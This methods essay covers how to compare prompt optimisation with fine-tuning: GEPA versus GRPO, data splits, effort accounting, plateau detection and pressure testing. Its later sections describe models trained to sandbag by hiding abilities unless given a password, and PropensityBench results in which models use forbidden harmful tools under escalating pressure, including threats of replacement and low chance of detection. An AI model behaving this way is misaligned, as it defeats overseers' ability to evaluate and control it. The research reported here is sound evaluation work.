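Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO has a model attempt each case several times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. Both methods started from the open model Qwen3 8B with the same simple prompts, so the experiment is directly relevant to the same-model claim. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

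| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: answer questions from several Wikipedia articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: find the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench: meet exact requirements for an answer | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA: use an outside model without leaking personal data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
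| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average is 6 points higher than GRPO's, but nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its average lead is less than a point. GRPO won on AIME-2025 by 6 points, but that test has only 30 problems, each attempted five times, so the difference amounts to fewer than two problems.

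The two methods also learned from different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA received written feedback listing the articles the system still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. Some of GEPA's advantage on these tasks may therefore come from richer feedback, and a training method that could use the same lists might have done better than GRPO.

The GRPO arm may have been weak, since it gained only 1 point on HotpotQA and lost 1 on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues adjusted three of its settings by hand and trained with LoRA, though a run that trained all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap between GRPO and GEPA. According to Kassianik and colleagues, the published GEPA scores come from single runs. When they ran GEPA themselves, three times per setting and with a different model writing the prompts, their scores differed from the published ones by −3.8 to +8.0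 points. Agrawal and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that prompt search can beat a plausible training run on the same model, but it doesn't show how GEPA would compare with a better-tuned run.

The claim that GEPA needs "up to 35 times fewer" rollouts compares GRPO's 24,000 rollouts with the 678 GEPA had used when it found its best IFBench prompt. Over the complete searches, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer. GEPA's totals consist mostly of runs on selection cases and omit calls to the model that rewrote the prompts. GRPO's 24,000 cover only training (500 steps of 48 rollouts each) and omit its periodic validation runs.

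None of the six tasks includes a user who pushes back against the instructions. A method that finds good instructions for searching Wikipedia could still fail to find ones that a model will keep following when a user argues with it.

### Identical scoring, different prompts

If each general model gets its own prompt, a critic may object that the models did not take the same test. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators of language models, addresses this objection by separating how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that was until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

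According to the guide, evaluators should always score all models with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings may differ, depending on the question. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should look for the conditions under which it does best, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its abilities. They should hold a prompt constant if they want to know its effect.

Prompts can work better when they are tuned for the model that will use them. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, and its average score rose 9.0 points over the starting prompts. With prompts that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 mini itself, the score rose 12.2 points. In this case, a researcher who tuned one prompt on the parent and reused it for the general model would have missed about a quarter of the gain from tuning on the general model directly.

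The Network's guide mainly covers capability tests and explicitly excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Keeping a correct answer under pressure is largely a propensity, because the model has already shown that it can find the answer. Applying the guide to the running example therefore goes beyond the guide's stated scope.

The extension is reasonable for claims about what prompting can achieve. Asking whether a prompt can make a model keep its answers is similar to asking about capability, and a badly chosen prompt would give a misleading answer. The extension fails for questions about how an assistant behaves with ordinary users, who write no special instructions. For those questions, researchers should use the model's normal settings, because a tuned prompt would hide the tendency they want to measure.

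The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* offers practical help with the search for effective prompts. The Institute uses "elicitation" to mean getting the best performance out of a trained model through means such as prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The paper reports research in which these techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Under the protocol, researchers should set a suitable baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of development. They should also fix obvious failures, try all the prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning, and report both what worked and what did not.

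The Institute wrote this protocol because a weak prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless, so its staff have a strong reason to make the prompts work. A team that has spent months training a narrow model has the opposite incentive. One remedy is to have people with no stake in the training build the prompted baseline, using the same development data and a clear description of the target behaviour. The failed prompts are also worth publishing, because they show readers how widely the team searched.

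### Splitting the cases

The cases that guide the search cannot also provide the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls breaking this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the data into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 cases, for trying things out by hand and reading what the model does;
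- a tuning set of 70 to 80% of the cases, for choosing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set of 20 to 30%, which researchers leave unread until tuning is over and use only for the reported result.

These percentages are a rule of thumb, and the guide notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. In the running example, the narrow model scored 84% and the general model 87% with their tuned prompts. On 300 held-out cases, the standard error of that 3-point difference would be about 2.9 points if the two models' errors were independent. Researchers would need about 1,100 cases to reduce it to 1.5 points, whatever share of the total that is. They would need fewer if the models tend to fail on the same cases, because some of the noise would cancel.

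Automatic search usually requires splitting the tuning set further, because a prompt can overfit the cases used to write it. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues used 150 cases for feedback, 300 for selection and 300 for the final test. Kassianik and colleagues let Claude Code read individual training cases but showed it only overall scores for the other two sets. In the running example, all versions of a question should also go into the same set. Otherwise, a prompt might contain advice about a question that appears in the final test with different wording.

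The same rules bind the training side, including its choice of learning rate, training data and checkpoint.

### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Suppose that researchers write 20 prompts and that each would make the model keep its answer in exactly 70% of all possible cases. They test each on 50 cases. By chance, some prompts will score above 70% and others below. The standard error of each score is

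√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065,

or 6.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the centre. The best prompt will therefore score about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5, or 82%, although it is no better than the others. On new cases it should fall back to 70%.

In the running example, the narrow model had a behaviour rate of 80%. A prompted baseline that scored 82% on the selection cases would appear to beat it, even though the baseline's true rate of 70% is 10 points lower than the narrow model's. Reporting the score from the selection cases can therefore bias the comparison towards prompting.

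The calculation assumes independent errors. If all 20 prompts run on the same 50 cases, the easy and hard cases are the same for each, so luck separates their scores less. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the apparent best would average about 79%. Using more cases also reduces the bias, and with 500 independent cases per prompt, the figure falls to about 74%. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints of a narrow model inflates its score in the same way.

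A held-out set corrects the reported score, but it cannot repair a bad choice. If one prompt has a true rate of 75% and another 70%, the worse one will score higher on 50 independent cases about a quarter of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, propose a way to decide how many cases a search needs for each comparison. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores on individual cases and τ is the standard error that researchers will accept, the number of cases is

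*s* = (σ/τ)².

For a behaviour rate of 70%, the per-case standard deviation σ is about 0.46. A standard error of 10 points therefore requires 21 cases, and 5 points requires 84. BudgetAPO estimates σ from 16 runs of the starting prompt, then draws one group of cases and scores every candidate on it. Scoring all candidates on the same cases improved the average result by 1.4 points compared with drawing new cases at each step. With a fixed budget, using more cases per candidate means testing fewer rewrites.

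Prompt selection has misled researchers before about how well language models can learn a task from a handful of examples. Earlier studies had often used many additional labelled examples to choose the prompt and the settings. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho chose prompts using only the handful. The results were only slightly better than with a random choice, and much worse than with the larger labelled sets. Labels used to choose a prompt therefore count towards the effort spent on it, even if none of them appears in it.

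### What counts as effort

Researchers can measure the effort spent on prompt optimisation and training in labelled cases, rollouts, compute, human hours or the tokens that each later use consumes. Two arms can be equal on one measure and far apart on another.

In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021), Le Scao and Rush measured the value of a prompt in labelled examples. They fine-tuned a model with an ordinary classification layer, and also with a prompt that turned the task into filling a gap in a sentence. They plotted accuracy against the number of training examples and measured how many more examples the ordinary method needed to reach the same accuracy, which was often hundreds. Both versions involved training the weights, so the figure is not the value of a prompt by itself, but the method can still be used here. In the running example, researchers could train narrow models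 on 50, 100, 200 and 500 conversations and see how many it takes to match the 68% that the parent scores with its tuned prompt.

Rollouts are easy to count and apply to both sides, but the count omits important work. Liu and colleagues count only runs of the model whose prompt they are improving and exclude calls to the model that writes the prompts. Yuan and Qian count each completed run of the task on one case. They let Forge finish, then set its total as the ceiling for GEPA and two other methods. They note that this equalises the ceiling, not the compute each method used, because GEPA can overshoot it slightly, another method can stop early, and the estimate for the third excludes some of its calls. The count also excludes GPT-5.5's work inventing and checking new cases for Forge. Setting the ceiling where the favoured method finishes may also help that method. Agrawal and colleagues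 did the reverse, capping GEPA at roughly the number of rollouts that its main rival, MIPROv2, had used.

Giving each method the same number of rollouts can still be unfair if that number suits one method better. Liu and colleagues gave BudgetAPO and five existing search methods 250 rollouts each, on seven benchmarks and five models. The existing methods averaged between 59.8 and 61.5%, a spread of 1.8 points. On MBPP+, a programming benchmark, the spread was 6.8 points, and the weakest method scored 5.9 points below the starting prompt. BudgetAPO averaged 63.5%, though its developers ran the comparison.

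GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of these runs. It often has to score that prompt on 300 cases before it can begin, which alone exceeds the budget. Researchers could truthfully report that they had "optimised the baseline with GEPA" when the final prompt was still "You are a helpful assistant." On Gemma-4-31B, raising the budget to 1,000 rollouts reduced the share of unchanged prompts from 71% to 5% and increased GEPA's average by 4.8 points. Readers therefore need to see the final prompt as well as the method's name and the budget.

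Compute would be a more complete measure, but developers of closed models do not publish how much each reply uses. Human hours matter because people write the specification, read transcripts and prepare training data, but someone who knows a model well gets more done in an hour than a beginner. Converting these measures to money makes it possible to combine them, although prices change and vary by supplier.

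### A sample ledger

The table below gives a hypothetical ledger for two arms of the running example, the narrow model and its parent with a tuned prompt. The researchers have 1,000 labelled cases, plus a few for exploration. They keep 300 of the 1,000 for the final test and use the other 700 for development.

| Item | Narrow model | Parent with tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to learn from | 500 training examples | 500 feedback cases |
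| Cases for selection | 200 | 200 |
| Versions compared | 24: six training settings with four checkpoints each | 24 prompts |
| Rollouts to learn from | 500, to generate the training answers | 498, to test 83 rewrites |
| Rollouts for selection | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Calls to another model | None | 83, to write prompts |
| Training | Six runs, 6 GPU hours in total | None |
| Human work | 12 hours | 12 hours |
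| Prompt length in later use | 40 tokens | 900 tokens |

For each rewrite, GEPA requires three runs with the old prompt and three with the new one, so the 83 rewrites took 498 rollouts. Of the 83 rewrites, 23 did well enough to join the starting prompt in the pool, and each of the 24 prompts then ran on all 200 selection cases.

The arms are nearly equal in cases, versions, rollouts and human work. The table doesn't convert the 83 calls to another model into GPU hours, so researchers should list both and let readers apply their own prices. Over a million conversations, the longer prompt also adds 860 million input tokens, which may matter more to a company than any development cost.

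The row for versions is easy to neglect. If the researchers had trained once with default settings and kept the final checkpoint, they would have compared one narrow model with the best of 24 prompts. Researchers more often make the opposite mistake and compare dozens of training runs with a single prompt. The ledger should also include abandoned attempts, such as training data the team threw away, and prompts it reused from earlier projects.

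Anything researchers create for one arm that could help the other should be available to both. Yuan and Qian gave the cases that Forge generated to both GEPA and GRPO, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On HotpotQA, the new cases raised GEPA's score from 66% to 75% and GRPO's from 57% to 65%. GEPA led by 9 points when both used the original data and by 10 when both used the new data. Its lead would have been 1 point if only GRPO had received the new cases, and 18 if only GEPA had. These leads are uncertain because the methods had unequal budgets and the test had only 100 cases, but giving the new data to just one method would clearly have changed the comparison.

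### Equal budgets or each side's best effort

The case for equal budgets is that anyone can check whether both arms had the same cases and the same number of attempts, so a team cannot pass off a careless baseline as "extensive prompt engineering". A comparison on equal budgets also shows someone with 700 labelled cases and two days of work which method will make better use of them.

However, to match effort, researchers must choose a unit and an amount, and either choice can decide the result. In tests by Liu and colleagues on GPT-OSS-20B, GEPA averaged around 60% with any budget from 100 to 300 rollouts but rose to 64.3% at 350, once the budget covered its first scoring pass on most tasks. A narrow model scoring 62% would have beaten GEPA at 300 rollouts but lost to it at 350. An equal budget can also limit both methods so much that we learn little about either.

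The alternative is to make each system as good as possible, however much effort that takes. This matches how people choose between finished systems, and it removes the need to convert GPU hours into prompts. A company that can afford a large training run has no reason to care that prompting would have beaten a smaller one. Best-effort prompting is also less expensive than many researchers may assume. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 in total running GEPA's searches on GPT-4.1 mini across all six tasks in the comparison above.

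Outsiders cannot easily verify that a team made its best effort. Effort depends on skill and motivation, and any team can say it tried hard. A claim of best effort is meaningful only if the researchers publish the ledger and the prompts, and stop according to a rule they chose in advance.

The effort given to each side should depend on the claim. For the same-model claim, roughly equal budgets are the natural starting point, preferably at several sizes to show whether the ranking changes. The best-available claim requires the best effort on both sides. For the impossibility claim, prompting should receive far more effort than training, since a longer search might find a prompt that works where a shorter one failed.

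## How to tell when prompting has plateaued

A team that promises its best effort on prompting still has to decide when to stop. Ideally it stops at a plateau, when more searching no longer improves results meaningfully. In the running example, the parent's best prompt might still score 68% after ten more rounds of search. There may be no better prompt to find, but three other problems can produce the same result.

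| Cause | Typical signs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The search method has stalled | New prompts repeat old ideas or add ever finer detail | Try another method, another prompt-writing model or a fresh start |
| The development set is too noisy | Rerunning one prompt changes its score about as much as rewriting it does | Use more cases or repeat each case |
| The prompt is overfitting | The development score rises while the score on unseen cases stays flat | Score the prompts on fresh cases |
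| Prompting has reached its limit in this model | None of the other checks finds a gain | Rule out the other causes |

Researchers can test directly for a stalled search, a noisy development set or overfitting, but they can only infer that prompting has reached its limit. The strength of that inference depends on how well they searched for better prompts.

### A stopping rule and the noise in its scores

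Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *MAPRO*, give a typical stopping rule. MAPRO improves the prompts of several cooperating models in rounds. If *S*ₜ is the validation score of the best set of prompts in round *t*, the gain in that round is Δ*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁. The search stops when

max(Δ*S*ₜ, Δ*S*ₜ₋₁, …, Δ*S*ₜ₋ₜ₊₁ over the last *T* rounds) ≤ ε.

The last term is the gain in round *t* − *T* + 1, so the rule covers exactly *T* rounds, and the search ends when none of them improved the score by more than ε. Zhang and colleagues give *T* = 3 as an example. With ε set to 1 point, the search would end after scores of 70, 75, 76, 75 and 76%, because the last three gains are 1, −1 and 1.

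The rule works only if ε is large compared with the noise. For a prompt with a true behaviour rate of 80%, the standard error on 100 cases is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If every new prompt also has a true rate of 80%, the search should stop at once, but with independent errors the score will still rise by more than 1 point in about 40% of rounds. With ε at 1 point, the rule would stop at its first opportunity only about 12% of the time. Raising ε to 8 points would increase this to about 80%, but a real gain of 5 points could then count as no progress. Scoring all prompts on the same cases reduces the noise.

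Noise can also end a search too early. Many methods compare each new prompt with the best score so far. If a prompt with a true rate of 80% happens to score 88%, a later prompt with a true rate of 84% will beat that score only about a tenth of the time.

Some studies fix the search budget in advance instead of deciding when prompting has plateaued. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (Choudhari, McIlwraith et al., 2025) compared four automatic methods for sorting the products of Viator, a travel booking company, into categories. Each search ran for ten rounds with about ten prompts per round and no early stopping, and the team averaged five runs for each destination. A fixed budget makes the methods easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether an eleventh round would have helped.

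### Separating luck from real differences between prompts

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, show how to tell whether a development set can distinguish good prompts from bad ones. Suppose that researchers test *N* prompts on one question and collect *M* answers with each. If prompt *n* has a true success rate of *p*ₙ, and *p̄* is the average of these rates, the expected variance of the measured scores is

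[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] Σ *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)/*M* + (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ₙ − *p̄*)².

The sum containing *M* comes from random variation in the model's answers and shrinks as researchers collect more answers. The other sum comes from real differences between the prompts.

For example, if 16 prompts have true rates that average 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each prompt is tested on 100 answers, luck accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the measured rates. With 1,600 answers per prompt, it accounts for only about a fifth.

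Gao and colleagues found that averaging over more questions shrank real differences between prompts, because a prompt that helped with one question could hurt on another. This problem was worse for competition mathematics than for following exact instructions. They used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to write better system prompts for a frozen copy of itself. This improved results on IFBench, which tests instruction following, but scores stayed flat when they trained on all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition. GEPA, another prompt optimization method, also improved results on IFBench but not on AIME.

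Two different methods had therefore levelled off on the same task. This was weaker evidence of a limit than it seems, because the flat scores came partly from the choice of development cases. Gao and colleagues then searched for the pair of AIME problems on which the candidate prompts differed most and trained on those two alone. The resulting system prompt beat GEPA's and also improved results on other reasoning benchmarks.

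In the running example, conversations where every prompt succeeds or every prompt fails don't help researchers tell which prompts are better. They could concentrate the search on conversations where only some prompts succeed, as long as they still use the full range of cases to choose the final prompt and report its results.

### The expected best of several prompts

A search that tries more prompts will usually find a higher score, so a single best score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score for each number of attempts. The paper developed this method for searches over training settings, but it applies equally to prompts.

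Let *P*(*V* ≤ *v*) be the share of observed scores that are no higher than *v*. The best of *n* independent draws is no higher than *v* only if all *n* draws are, which has probability *P*(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ. The expected best is therefore

E[best of *n*] = Σ *v* × [*P*(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ − *P*(*V* < *v*)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over the observed scores.

Suppose five prompts score 60, 62, 64, 70 and 71%. If we draw one at random, the expected score is their average, 65.4%. If we draw two with replacement, the probabilities that the best score is 60, 62, 64, 70 or 71% are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best score is 67.8%. It rises to 69.8% with four draws, 70.7% with eight and 71.0% with sixteen.

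Each doubling brings a smaller gain, from 2.4 points to 2.0, 1.0 and then 0.2. The gains shrink because the formula redraws from the same five scores, so its result can never exceed 71%, however good the untested prompts are. A graph of these figures would therefore look like a plateau even if better prompts existed. If the researchers tried a sixth prompt and it scored 80%, the expected best of four would rise from 69.8% to 75.1%, and the new curve would level off at 80%.

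The curve is still useful for comparing methods at the same number of attempts, but it assumes independent draws. Most automatic searches build each prompt from earlier ones, so researchers should count each complete run from a fresh start as one draw.

### Searches that stop too early

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) argues that prompt searches often stall because they keep adding detail. When a method revises a prompt to fix particular failures, its later additions tend to apply only to those cases. The paper's method, GRACE, gives the prompt-writing model three failures and three successes at each step and has it write one revision. GRACE keeps the revision only if the validation score rises. After five rejections in a row, it shortens the prompt, replaces specific rules with general ones and continues from there.

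On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, four rival methods could generate about 300 prompts each and ended between 85.4% and 90.6%. GRACE reached 94.2% in at most 80 steps. The rivals that learn from failures made most of their gains in the first two or three steps. GRACE also stalled early when Shi and colleagues turned off its shortening step, which supports their explanation.

One of GRACE's runs also shows how a stopping rule can end a search too soon. On CB, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the validation score rose from 89.3 to 94.6% in three steps. The next five revisions failed, so GRACE shortened the prompt at step 9, and the score reached 96.4% at step 13. The rule from *MAPRO*, with *T* = 3 and ε = 0, would have ended the search at step 6. However, the later gain was only about 1.8 points, which fits one extra correct answer in a set of 56.

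Shi and colleagues suggest stopping after 20 steps without improvement, because they found that further steps rarely helped. This limit is hard to compare with the three rounds in *MAPRO*, because their method, GRACE, tests one prompt per step, while other methods may test ten or more per round. A stopping rule should therefore give the number of prompts tested without improvement as well as the number of rounds.

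Prompt length is a poor guide to whether a search is still making progress. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method in which a language model tests a prompt on a whole set of cases, reads a summary of recurring errors and revises the prompt. On HotpotQA, most of the improvement came early, and the prompt kept growing after the development score had levelled off. It began with three short instructions and ended up with separate rules for postnominals such as "Jr.", units of measurement and names beginning with "University of". On Formula, a financial reasoning task, scores also jumped early and then flattened while the prompt grew.

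Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared Reflective Prompt Tuning (RPT) with three other methods of writing prompts for GPT-4.1. One of these, ACE, builds up a list of reusable strategies inside a fixed template. The table shows accuracy on Formula with each of four models writing the prompts.

| Search method | Starting prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
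| ACE | 71.1 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 83.0 |
| GEPA | 72.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
| MIPRO | 73.5 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| RPT | 72.3 | 84.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.5 |

The eight GEPA and MIPRO searches, run with all four prompt-writing models, ended between 74.0 and 78.5%, while ACE took GPT-4.1 to 83% or more every time. A team that ran only GEPA and MIPRO could easily have concluded that GPT-4.1 had reached its limit. RPT also ended at about 74% with three of the prompt-writing models but reached 84% with GPT-5. A convincing search therefore needs different methods and a strong prompt-writing model.

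The comparison may favour ACE somewhat, because the team used ACE's released code and starting prompt for this task but had to adapt GEPA's settings from a different task. The test also had only 200 cases. Even so, the higher scores show that better prompts for GPT-4.1 existed.

### What a flat total can hide

A total score can stay almost the same while many of the model's individual answers change. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) counts recoveries (*R*), where a new prompt fixes a wrong answer, and regressions (*G*), where it breaks a correct one. The net change is *R* − *G*, and the churn is *R* + *G*.

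One task was to decide whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay. GPT-5 replaced the one-line instruction to GPT-4.1 Mini with a six-step procedure. On 49 test cases, the new prompt corrected seven answers but introduced six new errors, so the score rose by one case, from 71.4% to 73.5%. With GPT-4o mini, another revised prompt corrected eight answers and introduced nine new errors.

These counts also show how uncertain a gain is. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a recovery or a regression, the standard error of the net change would be the square root of the number of changed answers. For the hearsay prompt, that is √13, or 3.6 cases, so a gain of one case is no evidence of improvement. On IFBench, a new prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed 12 answers and broke two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 1.3% of the time.

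Some answers change between runs of the same prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud reran a prompt on 42 IFBench cases, one result changed. On 30 AIME problems, one run solved four and another run of the same prompt solved three. Researchers should measure this variation before they attribute every change in results to new wording.

High churn at a constant score can mean there is still room for improvement. In the hearsay test with GPT-4.1 Mini, at least one of the two prompts gave the correct answer in 42 of the 49 cases, or 86%. A single prompt that combined their strengths might do better than either, but it probably would not reach 86%, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will get different ones right by chance with each prompt.

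In the same experiments, the six-step hearsay prompt clearly overfit the validation cases. It raised the validation score by 20 points, from 76% to 96%, but the test score by only 2. There were only 25 validation cases, and GPT-5 could read those whose results had changed. Across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases. In a separate check, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave the prompt-writing model the test cases as feedback, and accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld those cases.

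Prompt revisions can also stop improving results when they trade one kind of error for another. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write English exercises for schools. In the fill-in-the-blank exercises, the model had to list every acceptable answer and no unacceptable ones. The prompt grew from about 15 rules to 42 over four versions. With those four versions, in order, an automated evaluator passed 89%, 92.7%, 91% and 93.2% of the exercises that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for twelfth-grade students.

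Stricter rules reduced the number of answer lists with wrong entries from eight to three, but the number with missing entries rose from two to four. In the running example, a comparable prompt would make the model firmer against unfounded objections but also more likely to reject good corrections. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 96.7% with the same rules, so the rules did not prevent a higher score. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ceiling depends on both the task and the model's ability.

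Their evidence for a plateau is limited. Each version produced only 10 to 12 failed exercises, which implies between 90 and 180 exercises in total. The standard error of each pass rate would then be about 2 to 3 points, enough to explain both the dip to 91% and the recovery. The evaluator also reversed its verdict on 6.6% of fill-in-the-blank exercises when it scored them again. The team mainly added rules from one version to the next, so shortening the prompt, as GRACE does, might have produced further gains.

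### Whether a plateau marks the model's limit

Normally the best result a model could give is unknown, so nobody can check whether a search has reached it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) gets around this with model organisms trained to hide an ability by performing badly unless the input contains a password. It then tries to recover the ability without the password, using prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs.

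The results depended on the task and on how the researchers had hidden the ability. Prompting recovered it on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, prompting failed on the models whose ability was hidden more securely, but fine-tuning worked. Someone who tried only prompting would have seen a plateau far below what these models could do.

A working prompt still existed for every one of these models, because the password is itself text in the input, but the search failed to find it. A long search that finds no working prompt therefore doesn't prove that prompting cannot produce a behaviour.

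The counterexample is artificial, since developers do not normally train a model to respond to one secret phrase. In ordinary models, small improvements in wording probably lead towards better prompts more often, so a search can improve them step by step. *The Elicitation Game* therefore shows that a plateau can be badly misleading, but it doesn't show how often that happens. It also concerns hidden abilities, whereas the parent in the running example can already find the correct answer and merely fails to keep it.

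Fine-tuning helps separate the limits of prompting from those of the model. If a small amount of training raises the parent model from 68% to 80%, the model was capable of more than the prompts had produced. That result supports the same-model claim for the prompts tested, but another prompt might also reach 80%.

### A workable standard

A reasonable procedure for declaring a plateau has five steps:

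1. Before the search, state the smallest gain that would matter to the comparison.
2. Run at least three search methods that change prompts in different ways, with a strong prompt-writing model and several fresh starts for each.
3. Choose the best prompt on the selection cases, then double the total budget and search again, using some new starting prompts.
4. Compare the best prompts from before and after the doubling on fresh cases that no search has used, and count recoveries and regressions.
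5. Declare a plateau only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain is below the smallest gain that matters. Otherwise, double the budget again and use another fresh set.

Doubling the search is a stricter test than adding a few more rounds, because the extra search grows with the original one. A short extension could have missed GEPA's jump at 350 rollouts in Liu and colleagues' tests. Because the fresh cases influence the decision to stop, they must be separate from those reserved for the final result.

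Suppose the parent's original search used 5,300 rollouts and the researchers run another 5,300. On 300 fresh cases, the new prompt fixes 19 answers and breaks 17, for a net gain of 2 cases, or 0.7 points. The standard error is √36/300, or 2 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.7 + 1.645 × 2, or about 4 points. The researchers can declare a plateau if the smallest gain that matters is 5 points, but not if it is 3. If the new prompt fixed and broke answers at the same rates, they would need about 600 cases to bring the limit down to 3 points.

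The right threshold depends on the gap between the arms. The narrow model leads its parent by 12 points, so a missed gain of up to 4 points would not reverse that result. In the comparison with tuned prompts, the general model leads the narrow model by 3 points, and an unfinished prompt search for the narrow model could explain that whole lead. Researchers should therefore test for a plateau in every arm that uses a tuned prompt, including the narrow model's.

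## Testing behaviour under escalating pressure

After choosing the prompts, researchers can run every arm on the held-out cases. Arms that score the same on polite questions may behave very differently when a user objects.

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) found in *PropensityBench* that general models differ widely in how much pressure changes their behaviour. They gave twelve models from 2024 and 2025 simulated jobs in which a safe tool and a forbidden one could each, in principle, complete the task. Before any pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 3.6% of scenarios and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 3.7%. By the end of a series of increasingly urgent messages, Claude Sonnet 4's rate had risen to 12.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's to 77.8%.

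A simple formula shows how two arms can start level and then separate. Suppose that an arm keeps its correct answer with probability

*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*bx* − *a*)),

where *x* is the amount of pressure, *a* is the arm's tendency to keep the answer when nobody objects, and *b* is how much each unit of pressure weakens that tendency. Without pressure, *x* is zero and *b* has no effect, so two arms with *a* = 4 both keep 98% of their answers. If *b* is 1 for one arm and 0.3 for the other, they keep 50% and 94% when *x* reaches 4. More polite questions would measure *a* more precisely but reveal nothing about *b*.

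Training could plausibly give a lower *b* than prompting, because the user's messages can weaken the effect of a prompt in the same input. But prompting could also give a lower *b*. A model fine-tuned only on friendly conversations may not have learned to keep its answer when a user objects, while a prompt can describe the objection and explain how to respond.

### Building pressure in steps

Pressure can vary in type, intensity, the sender's authority and the number of turns. In the running example, the user might cite an expert or plead for agreement, mention a small or a severe consequence, write as a student or as the head of a department, and object once or five times.

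PropensityBench varies all of these. It has six types of pressure, called dimensions, each divided into five components. Every component has intensity levels from 0 (no pressure) to 10 (a catastrophe), but the tests use only levels 1 to 9. The table shows one component from each dimension.

| Dimension | Component | Level 1 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Time left before the deadline | More than six months | Less than an hour |
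| Financials | Loss of revenue | 1–5% | More than 95% |
| Resource deprivation | Processing power left | 95–99% | Less than 1% |
| Self-preservation | Risk that the agent will be replaced | 1–10% | 85–99% |
| Power-seeking | Share of the organisation the agent would influence | Less than 5% | 99.9% |
| Evaluation awareness | Chance that someone will detect a risky action | 90–99% | 0.01% |

For each scenario and dimension, language models wrote a sequence of twelve messages. A fixed plan set the levels of all five components so that the overall pressure rose with each message. The sender's rank also rose or stayed the same, on a seven-step scale from an automated notification to an executive or board member. Because the content and the sender escalated together, the results cannot show how much each contributed.

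A run begins with the task alone. The system prompt forbids one tool by name and describes the harm that using it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the software behind the tool, which it cannot fix. The agent can act up to twelve times before the next message arrives. The whole history stays in the input. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or gets through all twelve messages.

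Sehwag and colleagues built 979 scenarios involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (such as an agent copying itself or acquiring resources). Running each scenario once for each of the six dimensions gives 5,874 tasks. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of tasks in which each one used the forbidden tool.

| Model | No pressure | Up to twelve messages | Up to twelve messages, tool with a harmless name |
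|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all twelve models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

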